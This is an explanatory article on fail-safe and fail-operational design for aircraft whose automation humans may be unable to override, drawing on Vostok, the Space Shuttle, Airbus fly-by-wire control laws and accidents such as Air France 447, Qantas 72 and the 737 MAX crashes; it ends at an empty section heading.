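# Fail-safe design for autonomous aircraft that cannot be overridden

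## What an override is and how an aircraft can be beyond its reach

An override is a human command that replaces or stops what an automatic system is doing. An airline pilot overrides the autopilot by disconnecting it and flying by hand, and a drone operator overrides a programmed route by ordering the drone home halfway through. Designers of automatic flight have usually been able to assume that someone can do this. Fail-safe design for aircraft that nobody can override can't rely on that assumption. The flight computer may reject human commands or never receive them, or the aircraft may carry passengers who have no means of giving any, but the aircraft still has to come down without killing anyone. An aircraft is in lockout when a command from someone entitled to give it has no effect. A lockout can be a fault or a deliberate design choice.

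### The lock on Vostok 1

The first human spaceflight had a deliberate lockout. On 12 April 1961 Yuri Gagarin made one orbit of the Earth in Vostok 1, a Soviet capsule that could fly from launch to landing without him. Gerovitch, in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, counts four switches on its control panel, against 56 on the American Mercury capsule. In an emergency the pilot could manually turn the craft to the right attitude and fire the retrorocket that slows it for descent. But the engineers had put a digital lock on the manual orientation system, and the pilot needed a three-digit code to open it.

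They worried about the effects of weightlessness. Oleg Ivanovsky, who oversaw the capsule's construction, recalled "all kinds of wild fears" that a man might lose his mind in zero gravity (Isachenkov, 2011, *First Man in Space*). A pilot in that condition could take over a flight that was going well and wreck it.

The caution about manual control seems to have come mostly from the designers, who would have to answer for a failure. In the familiar account, it came from the doctors. Oberg (1981), in *Man and Woman in Space*, wrote that the manual controls were dead because space doctors feared the pilot would interfere with the guidance system. Later histories, which draw on Soviet diaries and documents, contradict this. According to Gerovitch, the physicians were not pushing for automation at all. Siddiqi (2000), in *Challenge to Apollo*, describes an argument in March 1961 in which the chief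 designer, Sergei Korolev, and several colleagues cut down the list of things the pilot might do by hand, while the physician Vladimir Yazdovskiy fought to keep it long. Korolev eventually gave way. The fear about the pilot was still real, and days before the launch Nikita Khrushchev asked whether a cosmonaut would stay mentally stable in orbit. Korolev had to give his personal assurance.

One proposal was to keep the code on the ground and radio it up if the automatic system failed. By Oberg's account, Korolev objected that the radio was more likely to fail than the autopilot, so the code might be missing just when the pilot needed it. It went into a sealed envelope in the cabin instead. The flight gives his objection some support. In the European Space Agency's timeline, *The flight of Vostok 1*, ground stations missed four of the five status reports that Gagarin sent in the last twenty-odd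 minutes before the retrorocket fired. Those messages were going down and the code would have been going up, but the losses suggest that the radio link was too unreliable to trust with a pilot's life.

The envelope also served as a crude sanity test. The theory, as the Canadian news site Castanet explains it, was that anyone able to enter the code must be fit to operate the ship. But Ivanovsky told Isachenkov that he whispered the digits, 1-2-5, to Gagarin while escorting him to the capsule, and that Gagarin smiled and said his instructor had already told him. Oberg gives the code as 1-4-5, but Ivanovsky's version is probably better because he was the one whispering. Ivanovsky and the instructor both knew why the lock was there, and they were evidently more afraid that Gagarin would lose time over an envelope in an emergency than that he would go mad.

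Gagarin did not need the code or the envelope. In the *Top Secret Report of Major Yuri Gagarin* (1961), which he delivered the next day, he described weightlessness as unusual but free of bad sensations. The automatic orientation had worked, and he thought a pilot could line up the craft by eye.

Four years later Voskhod 2, a rebuilt Vostok with two men aboard, faced the opposite danger. According to Gerovitch, as the crew prepared to descend, an error in the mathematical model made the automatic system register a fault in the orientation engines and shut them down. Without correct orientation, a safety interlock blocked the retrorocket. The crew could return only under manual control, but the designers had moved the manual controls to the left of the cabin to make room for new equipment. The commander, Pavel Beliaev, had to take off his helmet and lie across both seats to reach them, while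 Alexei Leonov held him by the torso so that he would not float up and block the sight. Both men then had to climb back into their seats to balance the craft before firing. That took 30 or 40 seconds, and further checks took a few more. They overshot the landing area and spent two nights in a snowbound forest.

Designers lock an aircraft's controls to stop a person from taking over when he should not, and leave them open and within reach so that a person can take over when he must. A single incapacitated pilot can create both needs, because he cannot fly the aircraft and may also interfere with it. *Cyber Safety and Security for Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)* (Driscoll, Roy and colleagues), a study by Honeywell and NASA engineers of airliners with one pilot aboard and a second on the ground, puts the number of British flight crew who become incapacitated at 30 to 40 in a typical year. Pilots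 having seizures have jammed a rudder pedal hard over, and others with dementia have worked the controls without knowing what they were doing.

### Four ways for a command to have no effect

In the simplest case, a computer rejects the command because its designers programmed it to. Vostok's lock did this, and so does airliner software that stops a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall the wing. Whether rejecting the command saves the aircraft depends on how well the designers anticipated the situation.

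A fault can produce the same result unintentionally. A broken sensor may feed the computer false data, or redundant computers may outvote the one correct input and treat it as faulty. To the pilot, this may look just like a designed refusal, because the stick moves and the aircraft does not follow. Voskhod 2 had both a fault and a designed refusal. Its software made a false diagnosis, and an interlock then worked exactly as designed.

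An aircraft controlled from the ground may never receive the override command, because the radio signal fades, terrain blocks it, or someone jams it. A command that does arrive may fail authentication, the cryptographic check that the sender holds the right key. On an encrypted link, the check that keeps out hijackers can therefore also block the rightful operator.

Finally, the people on board may have no controls. A passenger in a pilotless air taxi has only a seat and perhaps a screen. Any override has to come from the ground, which again makes it subject to all the problems of a radio link.

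### Why two radios are not enough

Engineers judge a system that carries commands by its integrity and its availability. Integrity means never acting on a wrong command or wrong data, so a link that delivers "descend" when the operator sent "climb" has failed in integrity. Availability means being able to act when asked, which a link that has gone silent cannot do. Driscoll and colleagues show that a designer who adds a second radio channel has to choose which of the two properties to improve.

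When a command is sent over two independent channels and the copies disagree on arrival, the receiver can detect an error but can't tell which copy is correct. Checksums, short codes appended to a message to reveal garbling, catch many errors, but Driscoll and colleagues consider them insufficient by themselves at the highest levels of criticality. At those levels, only comparing the two copies provides enough coverage. A receiver designed for availability picks one of the mismatched copies arbitrarily and acts on it, and it also accepts a single copy if the other channel is silent. A receiver designed for integrity acts only when both copies arrive and match, and otherwise discards them.

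Some invented figures show the size of the trade-off. Suppose that for any one message, each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of delivering nothing and a 1 in 1,000 chance of delivering a wrong command, and that the channels fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of no usable command | Chance of acting on a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two channels, either will do | 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
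| Two channels, both must agree | about 4 in 1,000 | at most 1 in a million |
| Three channels, any two must agree | at most 12 in a million | at most 3 in a million |

Accepting either message makes silence a thousand times rarer but doesn't reduce wrong commands. Requiring the two messages to agree nearly eliminates wrong commands, but it leaves the receiver with nothing to act on four times as often as a single radio would. Only adding a third channel reduces both silence and wrong commands, because two good copies can outvote a bad one. Each channel needs more than one antenna, since the aircraft's own body can block an antenna during a turn, so Driscoll and colleagues face the awkward task of fitting six antennas on one airframe.

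They also point out that the two properties are not equally urgent for a system that exists only for emergencies, because an occasional failure to work is much easier to accept than a takeover nobody asked for. A ground station that takes over when a lone pilot collapses will seldom be needed, so modest availability may be enough. But if it has to detect the collapse by itself, it must be switched on throughout every flight and never seize the controls by mistake.

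### No state that is always safe

Discarding two conflicting messages protects the aircraft only if doing nothing is safe. A train that loses its signal can often brake to a halt and wait safely. This is the classic fail-safe design, in which a failure leaves the system in a harmless state. Driverless cars can also stop, though less safely, but an aeroplane in cruise cannot.

Driscoll and colleagues use landing gear as their example. The wheels must be up for high-speed flight and down for landing, so no default position is safe in both situations if two controllers disagree. Circuit breakers have the same problem, though less obviously. A breaker should be off when a wiring fault could start a fire, but on when it feeds equipment that is keeping the aircraft under control. The usual solution is to replace a single breaker, switch or relay with four. Two contacts in series can still cut the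 current if one sticks closed, and a second pair in parallel can still carry it if a contact in the first pair sticks open.

A system of this kind is fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working correctly after a failure. This is much harder to achieve than fail-safe design, and for a long time many aircraft functions didn't require it because there was a pilot in the cockpit. An autopilot that detects trouble can disconnect itself, which is a safe failure if a competent person takes over. Driscoll and colleagues quote Paul Schutte of NASA as observing that computers are so reliable at their programmed tasks partly because they give up at the first sign of trouble. If no human can take over, disconnecting is no longer a safe failure, and the automatic system has to keep working despite its own faults.

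### One failure in a billion hours

The customary target for large airliners is that any given kind of catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take more than 270 years to reach that total, so no manufacturer can demonstrate the figure by test flying. Manufacturers have to argue from the design instead, by analysing how each part can fail and what the other parts do when it fails.

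A limit of one failure in a billion hours rules out relying on a single component. Driscoll and colleagues put the chance that one integrated circuit fails in an hour at roughly one in ten million, which is a hundred times too high. Two chips would both fail in the same hour only about once in a hundred trillion hours, provided their failures are independent. A shared power supply, a shared software error or a single lightning strike can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If such events occur at only one hundredth of the rate at which a single chip fails, they alone use up the whole allowance.

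At these odds, it is also unwise to assume that a broken part will simply go silent. Driscoll and colleagues warn of failure modes that engineers find unbelievable until they see them happen, and argue that at probabilities below about one in ten million per hour, a random fault can do nearly anything a malicious attacker could. The exception is a coordinated strike on several independent systems, which natural faults ordinarily do not produce.

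An override from the ground removes that exception. To be useful when a pilot is incapacitated, it has to reach the flight controls, the engines, the fuel system, the brakes and many circuit breakers, which connects systems that had been independent. A single fault in the override box can then look like a coordinated attack on all of them. Equipment whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet Level A, the strictest grade of design assurance in civil aviation. Driscoll and colleagues use an unofficial grade, "Level A+", for the override box.

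## Redundant flight computers and their fallback modes

In an airliner with mechanical controls, pulling the stick moves rods and cables that run to the tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, it only sends an electrical signal to the flight control computers, which work out how to move the control surfaces. A pilot who overrides the autopilot still depends on these computers, and the stick has no effect if they all stop.

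### From the stick to the elevator

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 with digital computers controlling all its surfaces in normal flight. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes how a command travels through the A320 and its successors. When the pilot pulls the sidestick, the flight control computers treat the pull as a request for a certain load factor, the ratio of lift to the aircraft's weight. They calculate how far to move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, and signal a valve there, which lets hydraulic fluid drive the actuator that moves the elevator.

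Sensors then measure how the aircraft responded, and the computers correct the elevator until the response matches the request. The most important of these sensors are the air data and inertial reference units (ADIRUs), which supply airspeed, altitude, attitude and motion. The autopilot's two computers also send their commands through the flight control computers. An Airbus has between five and seven flight control computers.

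### Catching a wrong answer

A system with three channels can vote. Each channel calculates the elevator angle separately, and the actuator follows the middle value, so outputs of 5.0, 5.1 and 40 degrees produce 5.1. This protects against one faulty channel, but two faulty channels can outvote the good one. If one channel has already dropped out, the remaining two may disagree, with no third value to break the tie.

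Airbus builds each flight control computer with two channels. The command channel calculates the order for the control surface, and the monitoring channel, which has its own processor, memory, power supply and software, checks it. If their results differ by too much, relays disconnect the computer's outputs, and the monitoring channel switches off a valve to put the actuator on standby. This is acceptable because another computer is already powered up and takes over almost at once, with little or no jerk at the surface.

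On the A340-600, the primary computer PRIM1 normally controls pitch. If it or one of its actuators fails, PRIM2 takes over, using different actuators and mostly different hydraulic supplies. After that, the secondary computers (SECs) take over. Four computers can control pitch, and any one of them is enough. According to Traverse and colleagues, three would have met the safety objectives, and Airbus added the fourth so that airlines can dispatch the aircraft with one computer already broken.

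### Failures that hit every channel at once

If the channels fail independently, redundancy greatly reduces the calculated risk of losing too many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three channels has a probability *p* of 0.0001 of failing in a given hour, and that the aircraft needs two of them. Each of the three possible pairs has a probability of about *p*² of failing, so the chance of losing at least two channels in that hour is about 3*p*², or 3 in 100 million.

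Suppose that 1% of channel failures come from a common cause that disables all three channels at once. The probability of such a failure is 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in a million per hour, which is more than thirty times the independent figure. The table shows the effects of trying to improve on this.

| Illustrative arrangement | Loss from independent failures, per hour | Loss from a common cause, per hour |
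|---|---|---|
| Three channels, two needed | 3 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| Three channels, each ten times more reliable | 3 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Four channels, any one enough | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in a million |
| Three channels, common causes cut from 1% of failures to 0.01% | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

Adding a fourth identical channel makes it extremely unlikely that all the channels will fail independently, but it doesn't prevent a single fault or event from disabling them all. Better components reduce that risk only in proportion to the drop in their failure rate. Making the channels less alike reduces it most, so that a fault or event that disables one leaves the others working.

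Airbus therefore designs the PRIM and the SEC differently. On the A380 they have different processors, specifications, software and automatic coding tools. Traverse and colleagues consider the SEC more robust because it has fewer functions. Airbus once relied on two design teams choosing their components independently. As the number of electronics suppliers shrank, the teams became more likely to pick the same part by accident, so they now agree in advance to pick different ones.

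Two incidents suggest that the expense is justified. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose. Both of the aircraft's equivalents of the PRIMs shut down, because a batch contained a component that could not tolerate the specified heat. On an A340, an unusual hardware failure in a single component disabled all three PRIMs until the crew reset them. Traverse and colleagues credit the dissimilar secondary computers with preserving control in cases like these. They also report more than 40 million flight hours for the Airbus fly-by-wire fleet. Two such failures in that time is one per 20 million hours, fifty times the rate that the billion-hour target allows for a catastrophe. Two events are too few for a precise rate, and there may have been others, but an Airbus with only one type of computer would probably have missed the target by a wide margin.

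### When the computers have to agree

Voting works well when a single actuator receives all three answers. It is harder when several computers must agree on a decision, such as which of them is in charge, because a faulty unit may send different messages to different neighbours. Driscoll, in *Cyber Safety and Security for Pilot Assistance*, defines this as a Byzantine fault, one that shows different symptoms to different observers and so makes them disagree. It can happen without malice or a software error. For example, a weak transmitter may produce a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1.

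Suppose computer A is faulty and sends a climb command to B and a descend command to C. When B and C exchange the commands they received, B has "climb" from A and a report from C that A sent "descend". B would receive the same messages if A were healthy and C were misreporting A's command, so B cannot determine which of them is faulty. C likewise cannot determine whether A or B is faulty, so B may climb while C descends, even though both are working correctly.

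A fourth computer, D, solves this. If A sends "climb" to B and C but "descend" to D, and each of the three passes on what it received, then B, C and D all have two copies of "climb" and one of "descend", so all three choose "climb". If A is healthy and D misreports A's message, B and C each still have two correct copies and one false one. According to Driscoll, tolerating one Byzantine fault generally requires at least four fault zones (sections that a single fault cannot spread between) and three independent communication paths.

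This matters for the ground override described earlier because its boxes would have to coordinate their actions across many aircraft systems. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that three boxes might therefore be too few. Adding units to survive failures also creates more messages that can go wrong, and the software that synchronizes the units may itself be a source of common-cause failure.

### The Shuttle's fifth computer

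NASA's Space Shuttle had four primary computers running the same software in tight synchronisation, so one programming error could disable all four. According to Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, a review panel judged this an unnecessary risk for the first test flights. The panel was concerned about the complexity of the synchronisation and the lack of direct manual control. Unlike Apollo crews, Shuttle crews could not bypass the electronics and power the reaction jets directly.

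Testing could not rule out an error in the Space Shuttle's primary software, which had more than 400,000 words of code for the first orbital mission. Humphrey and Price estimated in *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System* that trying every combination of branches would take more than 10,000 years of computer time. Paying a separate team to write the whole program again would have cost too much and duplicated functions that an emergency did not require. Instead, NASA had a partly isolated group of programmers write a reduced version for a fifth computer, which could do little more than take the Shuttle to a safe orbit or a landing.

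The designers allowed no data to pass from the backup to the primary computers, so a fault in the backup could not spread to them. The backup accepted only the data it needed to stay synchronized with the primary computers. It voted on the copies they sent, then checked that the result was plausible. The commander or pilot engaged the backup by pressing a button on the hand controller. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* describes how this manual switching moved the data buses, sensors, displays and control effectors to the single backup computer.

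Using separate programmers did not guarantee that the two programs were independent. To save money, the backup team reused data from the primary system's tests, and in one test case the two programs agreed closely but were both wrong. Chevers thought the error would have had little effect in flight, but the team did more of its own analysis afterwards. The reused test cases also tended to start from normal conditions, whereas a crew would switch to the backup only after a massive failure, when the Shuttle might already be close to losing control. The team devised about 100 more stress cases and combined them into 37 test runs.

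A few hours before the first orbital launch, the backup failed to synchronise with the primary computers because of a timing error in the primary system. Engineers needed several days to establish that the mission could have flown safely with the fault.

NASA had planned to remove the backup after the test flights but kept it because the number of errors found in the primary software was declining only gradually, and each round of changes risked adding more. No crew had needed the backup when Chevers wrote, so its record is little evidence of how well a crew would have used it. A crew member would have had to recognise, during ascent or re-entry, that four agreeing computers were wrong, and press the button in time.

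### Giving authority back in steps

When an Airbus loses sensors or computers, its software automatically switches to simpler control laws, which are the rules that turn a stick movement into a movement of the control surfaces, and the cockpit displays show the crew the change. Each step down removes some envelope protection, which is the set of software limits on angle, speed and load, and so returns some authority to the pilot.

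| Control law | Typical trigger | Limits on the pilot | Effect of the stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All three ADIRUs working | Software prevents stalls, excessive speed and excessive load | Requests a load factor |
| Alternate | Only one ADIRU left, or loss of all the primary computers | Warnings replace most of the protections | Still requests a load factor in pitch |
| Direct | No ADIRUs left | No envelope protection | Moves the surfaces in proportion to the stick |
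| Backup | Loss of all flight control computers | None | None on the A320, where the pilot uses pitch trim and rudder |

In normal law, the pilot has full authority up to the aircraft's maximum safe limit but cannot exceed it. To avoid another aircraft, for example, a pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will give the tightest safe manoeuvre. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris (2005), in slides also titled *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, explain that the aircraft stays within its normal envelope when the stick is released and flies at the maximum safe limit when the stick is against its stops.

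The limits depend on accurate sensor data. The computers can compare readings from three ADIRUs and discard a bad one, but if only one ADIRU is working, they can only partly check it against other instruments, such as an accelerometer. A protection that acts on a false reading could force the nose down in a healthy aircraft, so the designers have the aircraft warn the pilot instead and let him decide what to do. He can then exceed the limits if he has to, but he can also stall the aircraft by mistake. Losing all the primary computers has a similar effect even with good sensors, because the simpler SECs have fewer protections.

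Direct law makes the aircraft handle much like a conventional one. The computers set the ratio of stick movement to control surface movement based on flap and slat position, without using airspeed. A similarly simple law applies if the aircraft ends up far outside its certified envelope, where the more complex calculations might not hold.

The last layer is for the loss of all the computers. In an earlier set of slides, *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris (2004) explain that it keeps the aircraft safe while the crew restores the computers. This layer is mechanical on the A320 and electrical on the A380. Airbus claims no credit for it in certification, so the rest of the system has to meet the safety target without it.

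This sequence makes sense if a competent pilot understands what has happened. But it gives the pilot the most freedom when the computers' information is least reliable, and the pilot's instruments may be showing the same bad data.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes that sense airspeed. This was a common-cause failure in the sensors, which redundant computers could not correct. As designed, the flight control system rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle, and dropped to a lower control law.

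The pilots could still fly the aircraft, since its engines and control surfaces worked and it had been in steady cruise a moment earlier. But the pilot flying raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recovered it. In normal law, the angle-of-attack protection should have prevented that stall. The Flight Safety Foundation puts the time from cruise to impact at four and a half minutes or less. All 228 people on board died.

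The investigators drew attention to training, situational awareness and the "startle effect", the lapse in thinking that follows a sudden alarm. Driscoll and colleagues use the accident to argue that nobody may be in control for a period after a hand-back. The only measured takeover times they give are for car drivers. Audi reported that its drivers needed an average of 3 to 7 seconds, and sometimes 10, to pay attention and take control, even with flashing lights and spoken warnings. Audi was reporting on its own tests, and steering away from an obstacle is simpler than flying with false airspeed readings.

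It also measures the easiest part of the task. The crew of Air France 447 had several minutes, so a ten-second delay cannot by itself explain the loss. They had to work out which instruments to believe and what the aircraft was doing. After an engine on Qantas Flight 32 disintegrated, the crew spent 50 minutes sorting through warning messages and assessing the damage, even with five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual three.

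A pilot can also take over quickly and do the wrong thing. On Air Canada Flight 878, a pilot who had just woken mistook Venus for an approaching aircraft and dived to avoid it, injuring 16 people. Sometimes pilots cannot reach the controls. On Aeroflot Flight 593, a captain's son accidentally disengaged part of the autopilot while sitting in a pilot's seat. Children in the cockpit and the forces of the manoeuvre kept the crew from getting back to their seats before the aircraft crashed, killing all 75 aboard.

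These accidents were selected, so they can't show how often hand-backs fail. Pilots routinely handle autopilot disconnections, and those flights don't make the news. The cases do show that "the pilot takes over" is a poor assumption for a rare failure that also confuses the pilot. Failures of this kind remain after engineers have dealt with the common ones.

### When nobody can take over

Even an airliner with a pilot aboard could have nobody available to take over. Driscoll and colleagues give the example of a single pilot who has to leave the cockpit to investigate smoke. Some researchers have concluded that the autopilot on such an aircraft must have no hand-back mode while the seat is empty. It has to be fail-operational, and so do the sensors and power supplies it needs.

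An autonomous aircraft with the failure that occurred on Air France 447 would have to keep flying without airspeed readings. Pilots are trained to do this by setting a pitch attitude and an engine thrust that together are known to give a safe speed. A computer could do the same, because gyroscopes measure attitude without using the pitot probes. But the designers would have to foresee the loss of every airspeed reading and give the computer a tested way to carry on, since adding a fourth computer would not help if it stopped at the same point as the other three.

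Engineers disagree about how strict the standard for such a system should be. Traverse (2026), in *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, outlines a "virtual co-pilot" that would use AI to detect an incapacitated pilot and continue to a safe landing. He tentatively suggests design assurance Level B for it, one grade below the strictest, apparently because it would seldom be needed. He also lists limits on what it may do, and possibly a vote, as safeguards. If the virtual co-pilot has full authority over the aircraft, Driscoll and colleagues' case for "Level A+" is hard to reject, because it too would be switched on throughout every flight. A lower grade would be easier to defend if the limits were tight enough that a wrongful takeover could not endanger the aircraft, but a system that restricted might be unable to land it.

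## When a faulty computer overrules a working crew

On Air France 447, the flight control computers rejected false air data. Flight control computers can also mistakenly accept false data, and envelope protection may then push the nose down while the pilots pull on a stick that has no effect.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing disagree about how firmly the software should keep a pilot within the flight envelope. Airbus's limits in normal law are hard, so the pilot cannot exceed them however far he pulls the stick. The Boeing 777's limits are soft. Evans (1999) explains in *Safety in Avionics* that warnings sound and the controls grow heavier as the pilot nears a limit, but he can exceed it by using more force. He can also press a single guarded switch to control the aircraft directly.

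The difference matters most in a violent pull-up. Engineers design airliners for 2.5 g, which is two and a half times the load in level flight. They add a 50% margin, so the structure should survive about 3.8 g. Airbus software stops the pilot at 2.5 g. A 777 pilot who sees a mountain ahead can use the margin, or exceed it at the risk of breaking the aircraft. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who ran aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, thought it was obviously right to allow this, because hitting the ground would damage the airframe more than overloading it would.

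Pilots on Rogers' side cited a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further and disconnected. The aircraft then rolled over and fell from 40,000 to 9,000 feet in about two minutes. During the dive the crew pulled 5 g, which hard limits would have prevented. The force tore off large parts of the tail, but the crew landed safely in San Francisco.

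John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an Airbus would not have entered the dive. As the speed fell, its low-speed protection would have stopped holding altitude and let the aircraft descend to regain speed. The case is weaker evidence than either side claimed. The 747 went far beyond the 3.8 g that its margin covered, so the crew survived on strength that the design did not guarantee, and Lauber was predicting what a different aircraft would have done.

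Lauber's broader argument was that hard limits help ordinary pilots avoid both collisions with terrain by aircraft under control and losses of control, which together accounted for most fatal accidents. An airline pilot can spend a career rarely exceeding 1.25 g, so he has no feel for 2.5 g and may pull too little or too much. When the pilot pulls the stick fully back, an Airbus holds the best angle, retracts the speed brakes and applies take-off thrust, and it loses less height than if he judged the pull himself.

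Rogers proposed a compromise, a button on the sidestick that would allow an extra half g with each press, up to 3.5 g. Lauber objected that the extra half g could turn an incipient stall into a full one, and that Airbus had no data for training pilots to use the button. But he conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance. Airbus had a separate control law for aircraft outside the envelope, which Rogers took as a sign that the company expected some aircraft to end up there.

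Both men were arguing mainly about pilots who want to exceed the limits. False data creates a different problem, because the computers may calculate that an airliner in level cruise has already left its envelope. The most dangerous false reading is usually the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle grows too large, and the remedy is to lower the nose.

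### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began mixing false values with correct ones. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) concludes that the unit was probably labelling one measurement as another, so that an altitude, for instance, could be sent out as an angle of attack.

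To guard against this, the flight control computers compared the angle of attack from all three units. If the first or second differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This made a single spike harmless, but the designers had not allowed for a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired. Two minutes after the unit failed, the computers acted on a false angle and pitched the aircraft down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon.

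The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and fell 150 feet. It then responded normally, and he recovered after losing 690 feet in all. The command had ended by itself after less than two seconds, and he had not found a way to cancel it.

The crew then worked through the messages on their display. They switched one of the primary computers off and on again, as instructed, and selected another source of attitude data. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the aircraft pitched down a second time, and again it did not respond to the stick for at least two seconds.

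The ADIRU was still sending bad data and would continue until someone shut it down. Its self-tests could not detect this kind of fault in its air data. The crew did have a warning about the other half of the unit, which measures motion, but the warning kept reappearing among many other messages and false stall and overspeed alarms. After the second dive, the computers reported that they had dropped to alternate law and lost protections, which probably also left them unable to command a third dive. The captain flew by hand on the standby instruments and landed at Learmonth about 45 minutes later.

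During the first dive, almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

Even so, the A330 met its certification requirements. The ATSB judged it very unlikely that the design flaw could have caused anything worse, so the failure counted as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic". Regulators tolerate a hazardous failure about once in ten million flight hours, a hundred times as often as a catastrophic one. This was the only known case in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, but Airbus still rewrote the algorithm.

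### Lufthansa 1829

Qantas 72 had one bad unit and two good ones, but on Lufthansa 1829, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors failed. The Airbus A321 left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014 with 109 passengers. According to flight recorder readings in Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the first sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees during the climb, and the second stuck at 4.6 degrees a minute later. The third still worked, but the system discarded its readings because they differed from the other two, according to AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014*.

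An angle of four degrees is harmless at low speed, but a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. The computers therefore lower the threshold for stall protection as the Mach number (the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound) rises. In *AD 2015-0087* (2015), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reports that the rising Mach number activated the protection while two sensors were blocked. The threshold had fallen to the angle the stuck sensors were reporting, so the computers pitched the nose down.

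This order can sustain itself because a dive increases the Mach number, which lowers the threshold further, and a stuck sensor cannot register that the real angle has shrunk. According to a warning to pilots about the fault, which a user copied into the forum thread *OEB Alpha Prot*, in the worst case the crew could not stop the nose from dropping even with the stick fully back.

The crew of Lufthansa 1829 lost 4,000 feet. They could level off only by holding the stick back continuously, and they exchanged messages with maintenance engineers on the ground. If *David?*, a forum summary of the flight, is right, they first switched off the third air data reference (ADR), the part of the ADIRU that handles air data. This had no effect, which makes sense because the computers were already ignoring the third sensor, the only healthy one.

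The engineers then noticed that the first two angle-of-attack values appeared to be frozen. They suggested switching off ADR 1 and ADR 2, then said that switching off ADR 2 alone might be enough. The interim report of the BFU, the German accident investigation agency, records that the crew did this at 8:59, nearly an hour after the captain noticed something odd on his display. With two sources gone, the computers dropped to alternate law. The pilots could release the stick, and the autopilot and automatic trim worked again. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* lists no injuries or damage.

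The crew could not fully override the computers with the stick, so they cut off the data the computers were using. EASA later ordered airlines to replace the sensors.

### The 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, cables still connect the pilots' control columns to the hydraulic units that move the elevators, so it is not fly-by-wire in the same sense. It also lacks full envelope protection. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser, the large surface that carries the elevators.

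The original MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so it had nothing to compare a bad reading with. A pilot could stop MCAS by pressing the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot let go, and it could do this repeatedly. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the electric motor from trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled this cutoff for MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling.

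Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. In response to the false reading, MCAS, an automatic trim system, repeatedly trimmed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with his trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter corrections did not fully offset it. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

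The crew could have cut the power to the trim motor with two switches between the seats. Another crew had done that on the aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor. They trimmed the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel in the cockpit, and completed the flight to Jakarta.

This did not save Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. On 10 March 2019, shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees. MCAS trimmed the nose down, and this time the crew used the cutout switches. But the stabiliser was already far out of position, and the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still at take-off power. The force of the air on the stabiliser made the hand wheel too heavy to turn. Pulling back on the column kept the nose up but added to that force. The crew apparently turned the electric power back on so that the motor could move the stabiliser.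 MCAS then trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346.

On the 737 MAX, the cutout switches disabled the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS. On the previous generation of 737, one of the two switches disabled only the automatic trim, so the pilots could still trim electrically. Boeing changed the wiring on the MAX so that either switch disabled both the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim.

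The accidents also exposed a weakness in the case for soft limits, which rely on a determined pilot being able to overpower the software. On Flight 302, both pilots pulled back on the column together and still could not hold the nose up. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column.

### The A320 recall of 2025

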